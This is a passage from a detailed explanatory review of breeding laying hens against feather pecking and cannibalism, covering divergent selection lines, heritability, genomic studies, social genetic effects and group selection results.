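Su and colleagues allowed for this by analysing the counts on a compressed scale. If y is a hen's number of bouts in three hours, her score is:

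((y + 1)^(−0.2) − 1) / (−0.2)

A hen scores 0 for no bouts, 0.65 for one, 1.90 for ten and 3.01 for a hundred, so going from ten bouts to a hundred raises the score about as much as going from one to ten. This prevents a few extreme peckers from dominating the result.

On the compressed scale, the two lines responded almost equally. Between generations 1 and 5, the estimated genetic average fell by 0.41 in the low line and rose by 0.49 in the high line. Converted back into bouts per three hours, the figure for a typical hen would fall from about 1.1 to 0.35 in the low line and rise from about 1.0 to 2.7 in the high line. That is roughly a threefold fall and a 2.6-fold rise, so the low line changed at least as much in proportion. The uneven response in raw bouts is therefore poor evidence that feather pecking is easier to increase than to reduce.

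### Heritability and the evidence for a real fall

Kjaer and colleagues estimated the heritability of feather-pecking bouts at 0.2. Su and colleagues used more generations and the compressed scale, and estimated it at 0.17 in the low line and 0.14 in the high line, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07. Their estimates for single pecks were lower, at 0.14 and 0.11, which supports the decision to select on bouts. These heritabilities are fairly low, but hens vary so much in feather pecking that selection can still make rapid progress.

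Learning from neighbours could complicate these estimates. If hens copied one another, those in some pens would peck more than those in others regardless of their genes, but Su and colleagues found practically no such difference. They noted that the hens were adults and had spent less than two weeks together, so the test was weak. Chicks might learn to peck from each other much earlier, but chicks of the two lines grew up together, so early copying should have made the lines more alike.

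The evidence that the lines differ is solid, but the evidence that the low line pecks less than its ancestors is weaker. Its average fell from 2.82 bouts in generation 1 to 1.13 in generation 5. But the researchers published no counts for unselected hens of the same ages in the same pens, and the test age fell from 35 weeks in generation 1 to 27 in generation 3. A change in age or surroundings could have lowered pecking even without selection. Kjaer and colleagues wrote in 2001 that their data supported the idea that breeding could reduce feather pecking, but that this was "still to be shown".

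Su and colleagues had no control flock, so they used a statistical model to try to separate genetic from environmental change by comparing relatives across generations. They found a steady genetic decline in the low line, but the model relies on an accurate pedigree. *Genetic parameters and signatures of selection in two divergent laying hen lines* (Grams, Wellmann and colleagues, 2015) reports a second accident, which killed the high-line males in generation 3. Males from a control line replaced them, and the high line's average fell from 13.13 bouts to 4.88 in the next generation. Replacing every selected father should also have set back the line's genetic average, yet Su and colleagues' estimate rises smoothly through that generation. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the model's estimates of genetic change deserve some caution, at least for the high line.

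The breeder's equation gives a rough check on the estimated fall in the low line. Breeding from 30 of about 200 hens gives a selection intensity of about 1.55. With a heritability of 0.17 and Su and colleagues' figure for the spread between hens, selecting the mothers alone should lower the low line's average by about 0.09 on the compressed scale each generation. Selecting the fathers based on their sisters should add somewhat more. Su and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.10, which is small enough to be plausible. Both lines survived these early accidents and moved to the University of Hohenheim in Germany after generation 5. *Hens and roosters of two distinct lines differ in immune cell profiles* studied birds of the 20th generation.

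### A smaller trial that failed

An earlier attempt to breed for and against feather pecking was less successful. According to Kjaer and colleagues, Keeling and Wilhelmson (1997) started with 70 hens of Hisex Brown, a commercial brown-egg strain, and chose the eight that pecked most and the eight that pecked least. Among the offspring, 12 birds in the high line and 8 in the low line pecked feathers. The difference disappeared in the second generation.

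That result is weak evidence about whether brown hens respond to selection. Keeling and Wilhelmson had mated half-brothers to half-sisters, very few of the eggs hatched, and they had only 15 birds to observe. In the Danish lines, the standard deviation between hens was about two and a half times the average. If the Hisex hens varied as much, the average of a group of seven or eight would have a standard error nearly as large as the average. A trial of that size would probably have missed even a twofold difference between the lines. Kjaer and colleagues mention a trial with a Rhode Island stock in which researchers chose families with extremely high or low pecking rates and found significant differences between their offspring, so the response isn't confined to Leghorns.

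## Later generations of the feather-pecking lines and what else changed in them

Researchers at Hohenheim continued to select both lines by how many bouts of severe feather pecking the hens performed. Other flocks of high-line and low-line hens have different histories. *Genetic and neuro-epigenetic effects of divergent artificial selection for feather pecking behaviour* (de Haas, Pértille and colleagues, 2024) studied lines that were selected for seven generations and then mated at random within each line until generation 18. The University of Guelph in Canada has kept a high line, a low line and an unselected control line since 2015, and selects the high and low lines every year. Generation numbers can therefore be used to compare the amount of selection only within one flock.

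### Pecking rates up to generation 15

The Hohenheim researchers tested hens in mixed groups of about 40, half from each line. Observers watched the pens directly in 20-minute sessions instead of filming them. Grams and colleagues followed the lines to generation 11 and found that the low line's average stayed low throughout and declined almost undetectably. Iffland (2021), in *Genomic analyses of behavior traits in laying hen lines*, reports that in generation 15, 269 high-line hens averaged 10.3 bouts over seven hours and 221 low-line hens averaged 1.51.

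| Generation | Low line, bouts per hen per hour | High line, bouts per hen per hour | High line divided by low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 4.56 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 2.01 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 1.47 | 6.8 |

The low line's pecking rate never reached zero. The recorded rate fell by about two-fifths between generations 5 and 15, but this could be entirely because the Danish researchers counted gentle and severe pecking together, while the observers of generation 15 counted only severe pecking. The ratio between the lines is a safer measure because each team counted both lines the same way, and that ratio has hardly changed since generation 3.

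In *Divergent selection on feather pecking behavior in laying hens has caused differences*, Su, Kjaer and Sørensen (2006) compared generation 5 of the selected lines with an unselected control line. The control hens fell between the two selected lines on the measured traits, apparently including pecking. If so, selection had both reduced pecking in the low line and increased it in the high line.

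Pecking less did little to protect low-line hens from being pecked when they lived with high-line hens. In Iffland's mixed pens, low-line hens received 5.93 bouts of feather pecking in seven hours, compared with 6.12 for high-line hens.

### Why the low line almost stopped changing

Grams and colleagues estimated the heritability of feather-pecking bouts in generations 6 to 11 at 0.15 in the high line and 0.01 in the low line. The low-line estimate may be unreliable, because the statistical model suits scores that follow a bell curve and a great many low-line hens scored zero. If it is accurate, the low line had almost no heritable variation left for selection to act on.

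Hens that score zero for feather pecking may still differ in how often they peck. Suppose one hen averages 0.1 bouts of feather pecking an hour and another 0.3, with bouts occurring at random times. In three hours of observation, the first has a 74% chance of scoring zero and the second a 41% chance, so observers would often record the same score for both. In seven hours, the chances of a zero fall to 50% and 12%, so longer tests would help a breeder tell the two hens apart.

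Grams and colleagues also used a Poisson model, which is designed for counts and assumes that each hen's score varies randomly around her own underlying rate. With this model, they estimated about half as much genetic variation in the low line as in the high line (1.43 against 2.76 on the model's scale) and a slow, continuing genetic decline. These results may be too optimistic because the model has no separate term for lasting non-genetic differences between hens, so some of those differences can be counted as genetic.

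Weaker selection probably slowed the change in both lines too. The Hohenheim researchers tested 1,526 hens over six generations, about 127 per line per generation, and bred from about 60 of those. Keeping nearly half the hens gives a selection intensity of about 0.85, compared with 1.55 when the Danish researchers kept 30 out of 200. Even with the same heritability, choosing mothers would produce only a little over half as much change. In the high line, the researchers often could not breed from the heaviest peckers, because those birds were hard to handle and more of them died. The long plateau is therefore poor evidence that the low line has reached a genetic limit.

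### The search for the genes that changed

If selection acted on a few genes, the lines should differ most in the DNA around them. Grams and colleagues compared 41 high-line and 34 low-line hens of generation 11 at 33,228 markers, single DNA letters that vary between chickens. They calculated the fixation index, F<sub>ST</sub>, for each marker. It is 0 when an allele is equally common in both lines and 1 when the lines share no alleles. It was 1 at 17 markers, 12 of which lay within 13 clusters of strongly differing markers. The largest cluster was on chromosome 4.

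Small populations also diverge by chance, a process called genetic drift. Its speed depends on the effective population size, the number of birds in an idealised flock that would drift equally fast. For each line this was only about 35, because so few cocks became fathers. The expected share of genetic variation that a line of this size loses by chance in 15 generations is:

1 − (1 − 1/70)¹⁵ ≈ 0.19

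Grams and colleagues simulated drift to see how often it would produce differences as large as the real ones, and concluded that selection had shaped the clusters. However, because they were testing 33,000 markers, a result was convincing only if drift would produce it less than about once in 650,000 markers. They simulated 100,000, which is too few to establish a probability that low.

Iffland, Wellmann and colleagues (2020), in *Genomewide Mapping of Selection Signatures and Genes for Extreme Feather Pecking*, repeated the search in generation 15 with about six times as many hens. No marker passed the strict threshold, partly because drift alone could have fixed different alleles in the two lines more often after four more generations. The differences between the lines were also spread evenly over the genome, as expected from drift. With a second method, they looked for long unbroken stretches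 of DNA around favoured alleles and found only two markers that suggested selection, both in the low line. They concluded that feather pecking depends on many genes with small effects, so selection may have shifted each one too little to detect.

Drift also makes correlated responses harder to identify. The Hohenheim flock has only one high line and one low line, and they could differ in laying, fear or brain chemistry for reasons unrelated to pecking. Crossing the lines helps, because if two traits are still correlated in F2 hens, the same genes or neighbouring ones probably affect both.

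### Extreme peckers

In *Analysis of severe feather pecking behavior* (2009), Labouriau and colleagues argued that one dominant allele makes some high-line hens peck far more than the rest. Over eight generations, the pecking counts looked as if they came from a mixture of different kinds of hen. The heaviest peckers also differed from other peckers in the activity of 456 of the 14,077 genes tested.

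Piepho, Lutz and colleagues (2016), in *The presence of extreme feather peckers in groups of laying hens*, looked for a similar division in seven generations of both lines and in an F2 cross between them. They assumed that each population contained ordinary hens and extreme peckers, then estimated each group's average pecking rate and its share of the birds. Extreme peckers made up only a very small share of the low line, far smaller than in the high line or the cross, but selection had not eliminated them.

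Iffland analysed the cross in more detail, using a model that allowed hens within each group to differ and treated pecking as occurring in spells. *Meta-analyses of genome wide association studies in lines of laying hens* describes how five cocks and ten hens from each line in generation 10 founded the cross, which produced 960 F2 hens.

| Estimate over seven hours | Ordinary hens | Extreme peckers |
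|---|---|---|
| Share of the F2 hens | 66% | 34% |
| Average bouts per hen | 2.7 | 36.7 |
| Pecking spells per hen | 1.63 | 3.77 |
| Bouts per spell | 1.65 | 9.72 |

By these figures, the extreme third of the hens did about seven-eighths of the pecking. They differed from the others more in how long they kept pecking once they had started than in how often they started. However, observers recorded only the total number of bouts, and Iffland inferred the spells of pecking from how those totals varied between hens.

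It is also uncertain whether extreme peckers are a separate kind of hen. A model with two groups fitted the counts much better than a model with one, but a single group that varies smoothly, with a long tail of heavy peckers, could produce the same result. In generation 15, Iffland and colleagues again found two groups, with 37% of hens in the extreme one. However, they had pooled the high and low lines, so a two-group model would have found two groups even if each line contained only one kind of hen.

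The genetic evidence is against Labouriau and colleagues' proposal that a single allele can by itself turn a hen into an extreme pecker. Iffland analysed DNA from 817 of the F2 hens, and no marker passed the genome-wide significance threshold. An allele with such a large effect should have produced a marker that did.

Breeders can still benefit from concentrating on the heaviest peckers, whether or not they are a separate kind. Replacing them with ordinary hens would reduce pecking in Iffland's F2 flock from about 14 bouts per hen to 2.7. Iffland estimated the heritability of belonging to the extreme group at 0.35, compared with 0.15 for bouts in the high line. The higher figure does not necessarily mean faster progress, because it refers to an underlying tendency, as in the threshold model of broodiness. In generation 15, the heritability of the same trait was 0.26 on that scale and only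 0.14 when calculated directly from which hens were in the group. Progress from culling will also slow as extreme peckers become rare, just as it does for broody hens.

### Laying, feed and aggression

Selection against feather pecking did not reduce egg production in the Danish lines. During four weeks of laying in generation 5, low-line hens laid 24.4 eggs each and high-line hens 18.3, according to Su and colleagues. The difference may be smaller, because they also report that the low line's eggs averaged 59.2 grams and totalled 1,223 grams per hen, which works out at about 21 eggs each. The high line's eggs were slightly heavier, at 60.7 grams, and had thicker shells.

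Low-line hens also needed less feed to maintain their bodies. Su and colleagues estimated the daily requirement at 32.6 grams per unit of metabolic weight (body weight in kilograms raised to the power 0.75) in the low line, 38.0 in the control line and 43.4 in the high line. At 1.55 kilograms, the average weight in generation 15, a high-line hen would need about 15 grams more feed a day than a low-line hen. Poor plumage accounted for 60% of the difference. On a scale where full plumage scores 20, the high line averaged 11.6 and the low line 16.9. Greater activity could explain some of the remaining 40%.

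Aggression seems to have changed later. The Danish researchers found no significant difference in aggressive pecking in generations 2 and 3, but in generation 15 high-line hens gave 2.9 times as many aggressive pecks as low-line hens and made 2.5 times as many threats. Iffland suggested that the link between feather pecking and aggression might disappear once hens had settled their ranks, since her observers began a week after the birds came together. But the Danish hens had also been together for only one to two weeks, so timing doesn't explain why the results differ. Genetic drift might explain it, or further selection may have changed aggression too.

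### Brain chemistry

Falker-Gieske, Mott and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of the brain transcriptome in lines of laying hens*, measured gene activity in the whole brains of 48 hens from the two lines. Of 13,070 active genes, 423 differed clearly between the lines, but 305 of these have no certain function. The better-known genes that differed included several for receptors of the chemical messengers serotonin and acetylcholine, and *MAOA*, whose enzyme breaks down serotonin and dopamine. Bright light can set off feather pecking, so the researchers also compared brains before and after exposure to light. The light changed the activity of 28 genes, with no detectable difference in response between the lines.

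Many of these differences could have arisen by drift or resulted from pecking. Earlier work on the same lines had picked out six genes by their activity in the brain, including *MAOA* and one serotonin receptor gene, but Grams and colleagues found none of the six in their 13 clusters. Selection on other genes could still have altered the activity of these six. Drug experiments are better evidence that serotonin affects pecking, because they change the chemistry directly. De Haas and colleagues cite studies in which drugs that interfere with serotonin reabsorption reduced feather pecking.

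Iffland and colleagues searched for genes behind extreme pecking in generation 15 and found the strongest signal on chromosome 1. Chance would produce a signal that strong in only about 1% of such searches. The surrounding region contains 52 genes, three of which code for parts of a receptor for GABA, a messenger that damps down nerve cell activity. The researchers suggested that faulty receptors might fail to restrain pecking, but any of the other 49 genes could be responsible. The F2 cross doesn't support a role for this region, since the markers most closely associated with extreme pecking in that cross were on chromosomes 11 and 13.

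De Haas and colleagues looked for differences in DNA methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control how active genes are. They sampled the thalamus, a brain region involved in the stress response, from ten eight-week-old pullets of each line, and found that the lines differed in both DNA sequence and methylation. The tags attach mainly where the DNA letter C is followed by G. A line that has lost such a site through mutation also loses the tag there, so some of the methylation differences may only reflect differences in sequence.

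### Gut microbes

Feather peckers often swallow the feathers they pull out, and eating feathers changes the microbes in a hen's gut. This makes it hard to tell whether unusual microbes cause pecking or result from it. Iffland sampled two parts of the gut in hens from generation 15 and found that the lines differed in some of their microbes. Within each line, however, she estimated that almost none of the variation in feather pecking, aggressive pecking or threats was associated with differences in gut microbes.

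That result is evidence against microbes as the reason some hens in a line peck more than others, but it doesn't rule out an effect from adding microbes that the hens lack. *Regulatory T Cell Modulation by Lactobacillus rhamnosus Improves Feather Damage in Chickens*, a Guelph study, tested a bacterial supplement in mixed pens of high-line, low-line and control birds, and reported less feather damage along with changes in the immune system.

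### What selection may have changed in the hens

Selection on pecking counts could have changed a specific appetite for feathers, or it could have worked through general activity, impulse control or fear. The traits expected in low-line hens depend on which of these changed.

| What selection changed | Foraging in the low line | Other expected signs in the low line |
|---|---|---|
| Appetite for feathers | Normal | Little interest in loose feathers |
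| General activity | Reduced | Less walking and less pecking at any object |
| Impulse control | Normal amount, with fewer needless repeats | Better at withholding a trained peck |
| Fear | Normal at home, more in strange places | Quicker to leave a hiding place |

The evidence for a change in activity is good, at least in the high line. Kjaer proposed in 2009 that feather pecking is part of a hyperactivity disorder, after finding that the high line moved more. In a 2017 tracking study by Rodenburg and colleagues, which Iffland cites, high-line hens walked about twice as far as low-line and control hens. High-line hens also peck more than control hens at a key and at images on a computer screen, so selection must have changed more than their interest in feathers.

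Breeders might use trackers to find likely feather peckers, since watching thousands of hens for hours is too expensive. But a breeder who chose the hens that walked least would be selecting directly for inactivity. If the link between activity and pecking were weak, the flock could become sluggish and still peck almost as much.

Heinsius, van Staaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Chickens selected for feather pecking can inhibit prepotent motor responses*, tested impulse control in ten high-line and ten control hens at Guelph. Each hen learned to peck a key at one signal and hold back at another, and earned food for responding correctly to either. Hens with poor impulse control would be expected to peck more often before any signal came or when they were supposed to wait, and the high-line hens did neither significantly more than the controls. Both groups learned the task equally fast. Hens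 that pecked feathers also performed as well as hens that rarely pecked them, whichever line they came from.

Twenty hens are too few to exclude a modest difference, and the Guelph lines pecked at similar rates, with 1.4 pecking bouts per hen in the high line and 1.0 in the control line during an hour of film. However, Heinsius and colleagues point out that their result agrees with that of an earlier, larger experiment, in which high-line hens were less likely than control hens to repeat a choice needlessly. Poor impulse control is therefore unlikely to explain the high line's pecking, although neither experiment shows whether low-line hens have unusually good control.

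The results for fear conflict. Iffland tested the F2 hens by putting each one in a dark box, opening a door and timing how long she took to come out. By her description, hens that came out within three minutes scored 1 and the others scored 0. Among adults, this score had a genetic correlation of 0.49 with extreme pecking, with an uncertainty of 0.19. Iffland took this to mean that extreme peckers were more fearful, but with that scoring, a positive correlation should mean that they came out more readily. A 2018 study by Van der Eijk and colleagues also found that birds that pecked more were less fearful, which Iffland contrasts with earlier work linking feather pecking to greater fear. A breeder who used fear tests to select against pecking could easily select in the wrong direction.

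Feather pecking may be misdirected foraging. De Haas, Nielsen and colleagues reported in 2010 that selection on feather pecking had affected both foraging and the response to novelty. This is evidence against a change confined to feather pecking, but it does not show that selection acted on foraging directly, because selection on activity could have altered foraging as a side effect.

In *Uncovering causal relationships between feather pecking and related behaviours*, Kjaer, Lutz and colleagues used structural equation models to try to separate such influences. These models start from a proposed chain of causes and estimate how strongly each trait would have to affect the next to produce the observed correlations. Feather eating had a strong effect on feather pecking, and aggression and general activity had substantial effects. Foraging and fear, measured by activity in an open arena, had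 no clear effect. The method can't prove that the proposed chain is right. In this model, hens peck because they want to eat feathers, but they may also acquire the taste by pecking.

An appetite for feathers and high general activity together fit the high line better than impulse control or fear does. The low line is harder to interpret because many behavioural tests compared only high-line hens with controls. In the tracking study, the high line differed from both other groups, and there was no sign that selection had made low-line hens unusually inactive. They may peck less because they want feathers less. An experimenter could test this by offering loose feathers to low-line and control hens in single cages, where they have no flockmates to peck, and measuring how much the same hens forage in litter. If the low-line hens ate fewer feathers but foraged as much as the controls, selection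 would have weakened the appetite for feathers but not the urge to forage.

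## Breeding hens by the survival of their group

A breeding company can't afford to watch thousands of hens for feather pecking, but it can count deaths. Among hens with untrimmed beaks, many deaths come from cannibalism, which is pecking that fatally wounds another bird. It may follow severe feather pecking or begin as vent pecking, a largely separate problem. Breeding from the survivors can make the problem worse, because a hen that kills her cage mates often survives.

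### Social genetic effects

A social genetic effect is the influence of one animal's genes on another animal's record. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the standard model. For a hen in a cage of four, it is:

P = D + S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + E

P is the number of days she survives compared with the flock average. D is the direct effect of her own genes on her survival. S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the social genetic effects of her three cage mates, and E covers all non-genetic effects. In a flock with cannibalism, a hen's D mostly reflects how well she avoids becoming a victim, and her S reflects how much harm she does by pecking.

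Her own S is missing from her record, because it appears only in the records of her cage mates. In a cage of n hens, the full effect of her genes on the flock is her total breeding value, T:

T = D + (n − 1)S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hen in a cage of four quiet hens lives 300 days. A pecker lives 20 days longer, perhaps because she drives others from the feeder, but shortens each cage mate's life by 15 days. Her total effect on the days lived in the cage, T, is 20 + 3 × (−15) = −25. A breeder has sixteen hens, half of them peckers, in four cages.

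| Cage | Peckers | Days each pecker lives | Days each quiet hen lives | Cage average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 320 | 285 | 293.75 |
| B and C | 2 | 305 | 270 | 287.5 |
| D | 3 | 290 | 255 | 281.25 |

In every cage the peckers outlive the quiet hens by 35 days. This example ignores the fathers and assumes that daughters take fully after their mothers. If the breeder keeps the four longest-lived hens, all of which are peckers, the next generation consists entirely of peckers and lives 275 days on average, down from 287.5. If the breeder instead keeps the four hens of cage A, only a quarter of the next generation are peckers and the average rises to 293.75 days.

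Caging sisters together works even better. If pecking runs in families, some cages hold only peckers, which live 275 days, and others hold only quiet hens, which live 300. The breeder can then remove the peckers in one step. Even choosing individual hens would work, because the peckers could peck only each other.

Individual selection doesn't always fail in real hens. Ellen and colleagues used published estimates for White Leghorn lines and commercial crosses to predict how many days of survival one generation of each selection method would add at the same selection intensity.

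| What the breeder selects | Cage mates | Purebred hens | Crossbred hens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual hens | Unrelated | +9.7 days | −8.1 days |
| Best individual hens | Full sisters | +15.5 | +8.1 |
| Best groups | Unrelated | +9.6 | +10.5 |
| Best groups | Full sisters | +22.1 | +24.1 |
| Hens whose sisters survive best, judged on ten cages | Full sisters | +30.4 | +35.0 |

In the purebred lines, hens with good genes for their own survival were not clearly worse for their cage mates. In the crosses, such hens were worse for their cage mates, with genetic correlations between −0.37 and −0.83. This matters commercially because farmers keep crossbred hens.

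Survival also appears more heritable under this model. An ordinary analysis of the crosses, which ignores cage mates, gives a heritability of only 0.05 to 0.06. When Ellen and colleagues included social effects, the heritable variation rose to between 17% and 26% of all the variation in survival. Cage mates contribute even more to feather cover, where *Plumage condition in laying hens* attributes 70% to 94% of the heritable variation to the genes of the other birds in the cage.

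### Muir and Craig's group-selected Leghorns

An early test used injuries instead of deaths. Craig and Muir (1993), in *Selection for Reduction of Beak-Inflicted Injuries Among Caged Hens*, started from stock known for wounding each other when their beaks were intact. They housed pullets six to a cage, grouped them into families of 30 or 36 daughters of the same cock, and chose families by the average number of days without a beak injury between 16 and 40 weeks of age. After two generations, the selected hens averaged 164.8 injury-free days and the unselected hens 155.3. The period was about 168 days long, so the selected hens lost roughly 3 days to injury, compared with 13 for the unselected hens.

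From this response, Craig and Muir calculated a heritability of 0.65 for family averages, with a standard error of 0.13. The heritability for single hens would be much lower, because averaging over 30 or more pullets cancels out most of the chance differences between them. By the usual formula for half-sisters, a heritability of about 0.16 for single hens is enough to give 0.65 for families of 36. Estimates from the founding stock were far lower, at 0.05 to 0.17 for families, and none was statistically significant. Selection did not change which parts of the body the hens injured. About 30% of injuries were around the vent, so selection seems to have reduced vent pecking along with other injurious pecking.

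William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University in Indiana, had begun a longer experiment in 1982. He housed each cock's daughters together, with their beaks intact, and kept or rejected the whole family based on its survival and egg laying (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

| Measure over one year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
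| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Roughly 90 of the 146 extra eggs per hen came from living longer, since hens that lived 348 days but laid at the old rate would have produced about 181 each. The rest came from a higher laying rate. Breeding against cannibalism evidently need not reduce egg production.

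Muir also kept an unselected line, but in single-bird cages, where no hen could peck another. Its mortality in generation 6 was 9.1%, almost the same as in the selected hens kept in groups. This is good evidence that few of the selected hens were still dying from pecking, and Muir inferred that trimming their beaks would save hardly any more. The comparison does not show how many unselected hens would have died in group cages that year. Most of the improvement had come by generation 3, one generation after mortality was 68%. Selection on family averages can act fast, but the drop was so sudden that something in the hens' surroundings probably improved as well.

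A comparison in generation 7 avoids this problem, because the selected, unselected and commercial hens lived in the same kinds of cage at the same time. According to Ellen and colleagues, the selected hens had significantly better plumage than both other stocks and weighed about the same. In a second paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) reported that, in cages of twelve, the selected hens threatened and fought each other less than the unselected hens did, and the commercial hens fought most.

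Selection did not reduce every kind of aggression. When Craig and Muir staged contests between pairs of hens, selected and unselected hens did equally well. Selected cocks were more aggressive than unselected ones and tended to dominate them. The cocks in these tests lived in single cages, and breeders selected families only by how groups of hens performed, so a cock's fights never counted against his family.

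### The Dutch low-mortality line

Muir's method does not suit a breeding company, which keeps its candidates in single cages to record each hen's eggs. Ellen (2009), in *Genetics of survival in cannibalistic laying hens*, worked out an alternative with the breeding company Hendrix Genetics. The candidates stay in single cages, while their full sisters live with intact beaks in family cages of four. The breeder selects candidates by how long their sisters survive.

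After one round of selection, about 20% of the low-mortality line died, compared with 30% of the control line. Ellen reported survival separately for two batches of chicks that hatched in different weeks. It was 84.8% and 73.9% in the low-mortality line, and 72.2% and 51.3% in a third line selected for poor survival. Survival therefore differed about as much between hatching weeks as between these two lines.

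The advantage disappeared in the second generation. Survival was 74.6% in the control line and between 54.9% and 72.7% in batches of the low-mortality line. Ellen found no significant effect of selection after adjusting for hatching week. However, the comparison was poor because the low-mortality chicks had older mothers (a year and a half old, against one year for the controls) and only 43% of the low-mortality eggs hatched, against 65% of the control eggs.

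The experiment ran for six generations on three sites. In *Genetic selection on social genetic effects to reduce feather pecking in layers*, Ellen, Visscher and Bijma concluded that the site affected survival too strongly for them to follow progress from one generation to the next. They could measure a response only in the three generations that had a control and a poor-survival line on the same site.

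| Generation | Low-mortality line minus control | Low-mortality line minus poor-survival line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13 days | +29 days |
| 5 | −12 days | +28 days |
| 6 | +19 days | +26 days |

The gap between the two selected lines is consistent and shows that the trait responds to breeding. The comparison with the control is erratic. It also can't measure the total effect of six generations of selection, because the breeders filled the later control groups with candidates left over after they had picked the parents of the other two lines. Those controls apparently descended from the low-mortality line, so each comparison measures only recent selection.

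Trade reports made the progress look smoother. Poultry World's *Research* reported mortality of 33% after the second round and then 18% and 12% after the third. But the third generation lived on a different site, and survival within a single generation could differ by 20% between two sites.

Weak selection was another problem. The breeders had to choose parents at about 55 weeks of age, before most of the deaths among their sisters. Selection intensity was between 0.09 and 0.52 in each generation, compared with about 1.55 for hens in the Danish lines. Ellen and colleagues expected gains of only 1.3 to 5 days a generation, which chance and housing could easily hide.

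### Whether the hens pecked less

A family can survive well because its members rarely peck, or because they avoid or survive pecks well. Group selection favours both traits, since T is the sum of their effects. Ellen estimated that about two-thirds of the heritable variation in survival in three purebred lines came from the genetic effects of cage mates. Selection on family survival therefore probably reduced the harm hens did more than it improved their ability to avoid or survive it.

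The wound data partly support that estimate. Rodenburg, Uitdehaag and colleagues (2009), in *The effects of selection on low mortality and brooding*, raised second-generation hens in floor pens and examined them at 42 weeks. Pecking had wounded the toes of 20% of low-mortality hens and 35% of controls. The low-mortality hens also had slightly less comb damage, which is usually a sign of aggressive pecking. Plumage did not differ, but neither line had lost many feathers, perhaps because the pens contained sand and wood shavings to peck at. The test for toe wounds seems to have treated hens in the same pen as independent. One toe pecker can wound several penmates, so the difference in toe wounds is less certain than it appears.

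None of these results is a direct count of pecks. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by housing single low-mortality hens with groups of control hens, and single control hens with groups of low-mortality hens. If the low-mortality hens pecked less, the control hens living with them would keep better feathers and survive longer. If the low-mortality hens were only harder to injure, only they would benefit.

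Reduced fear may also have changed how the hens pecked. Rodenburg and colleagues placed chicks alone in an unfamiliar arena at five or six weeks old, and the low-mortality chicks walked more and gave more distress calls. The researchers took both as signs of less fear or a stronger wish for company, because frightened chicks tend to freeze in silence. In *Laying hens selected for low mortality*, Nordquist, Heerkens and colleagues (2011) tested nine chicks of each line from the fourth generation. In a maze with other chicks at the end, the control chicks never left the start box, while most low-mortality chicks got through. The low-mortality chicks also approached a familiar person sooner. But the two lines had behaved alike in an open arena at seven days old, and did equally well in a memory test.

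Muir's hens are evidence that group selection can work without changing how fearful hens are. Craig and Muir tested how their hens reacted to frightening and frustrating situations, and the selected hens seldom differed from the unselected ones. In the Dutch work, the greater boldness may have come from chance differences between small breeding populations, or from changes in the control line, which the company went on selecting for production.

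Rodenburg (2011), in *Preventing feather pecking in laying hens*, reported that low-mortality chicks pecked and scratched at the ground more than control chicks in their first four weeks, and did much less toe pecking as adults. If selection had simply weakened their urge to peck, they should have foraged less. Rodenburg thought the chicks had better learned to aim their pecks at the ground instead of at each other. If he is right, selection reduced the injuries and left the ancestral urge to forage intact.

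Ellen found that first-generation hens of the low-mortality line started laying later, a change breeders would not have chosen. Between 18 and 24 weeks of age they averaged 12.6 eggs in one batch and 11.4 in the other, compared with about 13.5 in the poor-survival line. Companies had been selecting for early laying for years, and Ellen suggested that they might have unknowingly bred for more cannibalism. The history of one commercial line is consistent with her suggestion. According to Poultry World's *Gentler laying hens that still produce eggs to industry standard*, its egg production rose over more than 20 years of selection while deaths from aggression and cannibalism among untrimmed hens increased about tenfold.

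### Letting hens die to measure the trait

Selection on survival requires some hens to die. The breeder has to leave beaks intact, house the hens in groups and not intervene when they peck each other, because rescuing a victim would make her family's survival look better than it is. More than two-thirds of Muir's generation 2 hens died within a year. In Ellen's first generation, nearly half of one batch died in the poor-survival line, which was bred only for comparison.

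Protecting the test birds makes heritable differences in survival harder to measure. Ellen and Bijma, in *Breeding programs to improve survival time in laying hens*, compared populations with different death rates and found that these differences were larger where more hens died. If 5% of hens die, nearly all families have similar survival. In an experiment on pigs, researchers selected animals for their social effect on the growth of their penmates, and the offspring bit each other less but grew no faster. One possible reason, according to Ellen and colleagues, is that the staff had limited harmful biting to protect the animals.

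Breeders can avoid some of the deaths by selecting on an earlier sign of damage. Craig and Muir's injury-free days are one example. Feather cover is another, since a hen loses feathers long before she dies. Average feather cover also still differs between families in flocks where few hens die.

The deaths of a few thousand test birds might be justified if they saved millions of hens from dying the same way. Ellen's thesis argues that breeding for robustness is ethically justifiable even if the birds lose some of their integrity, meaning roughly their wholeness as the kind of animal they are. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, suggest that birds better fitted to their housing might be more content. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* objects that such breeding changes the animal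 to suit the environment and could produce birds that are less reactive in general.

Turner, Conington and Dwyer (2015), in *Opinion paper*, raise a related problem with pigs bred to fight less. Those pigs may have no wish to fight, be better at avoiding needless fights, or be afraid. The paper also warns that farmers must not use calmer animals as a reason to let conditions deteriorate. Hens face that risk too, because a line that survives in crowded, barren cages makes it cheaper to keep using such cages.

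### What breeding companies do now

Companies now select against the damage from pecking, mostly by comparing families. In the usual test, a cock's crossbred daughters live together in small groups. Their average performance includes the effects they have on each other, so a breeder selects on these effects without estimating them separately. Hendrix Genetics treats feather cover as a social trait and, in *Making the link to select for a good feather cover* (2019), announced that it had added feathering to its breeding programme. *Comparison of linear mixed models for genetic feather score analysis* (2025) confirms that some breeders include feather scores in the index they use to rank birds, and explains that scores from groups of sisters reflect both the birds that peck and those that are pecked.

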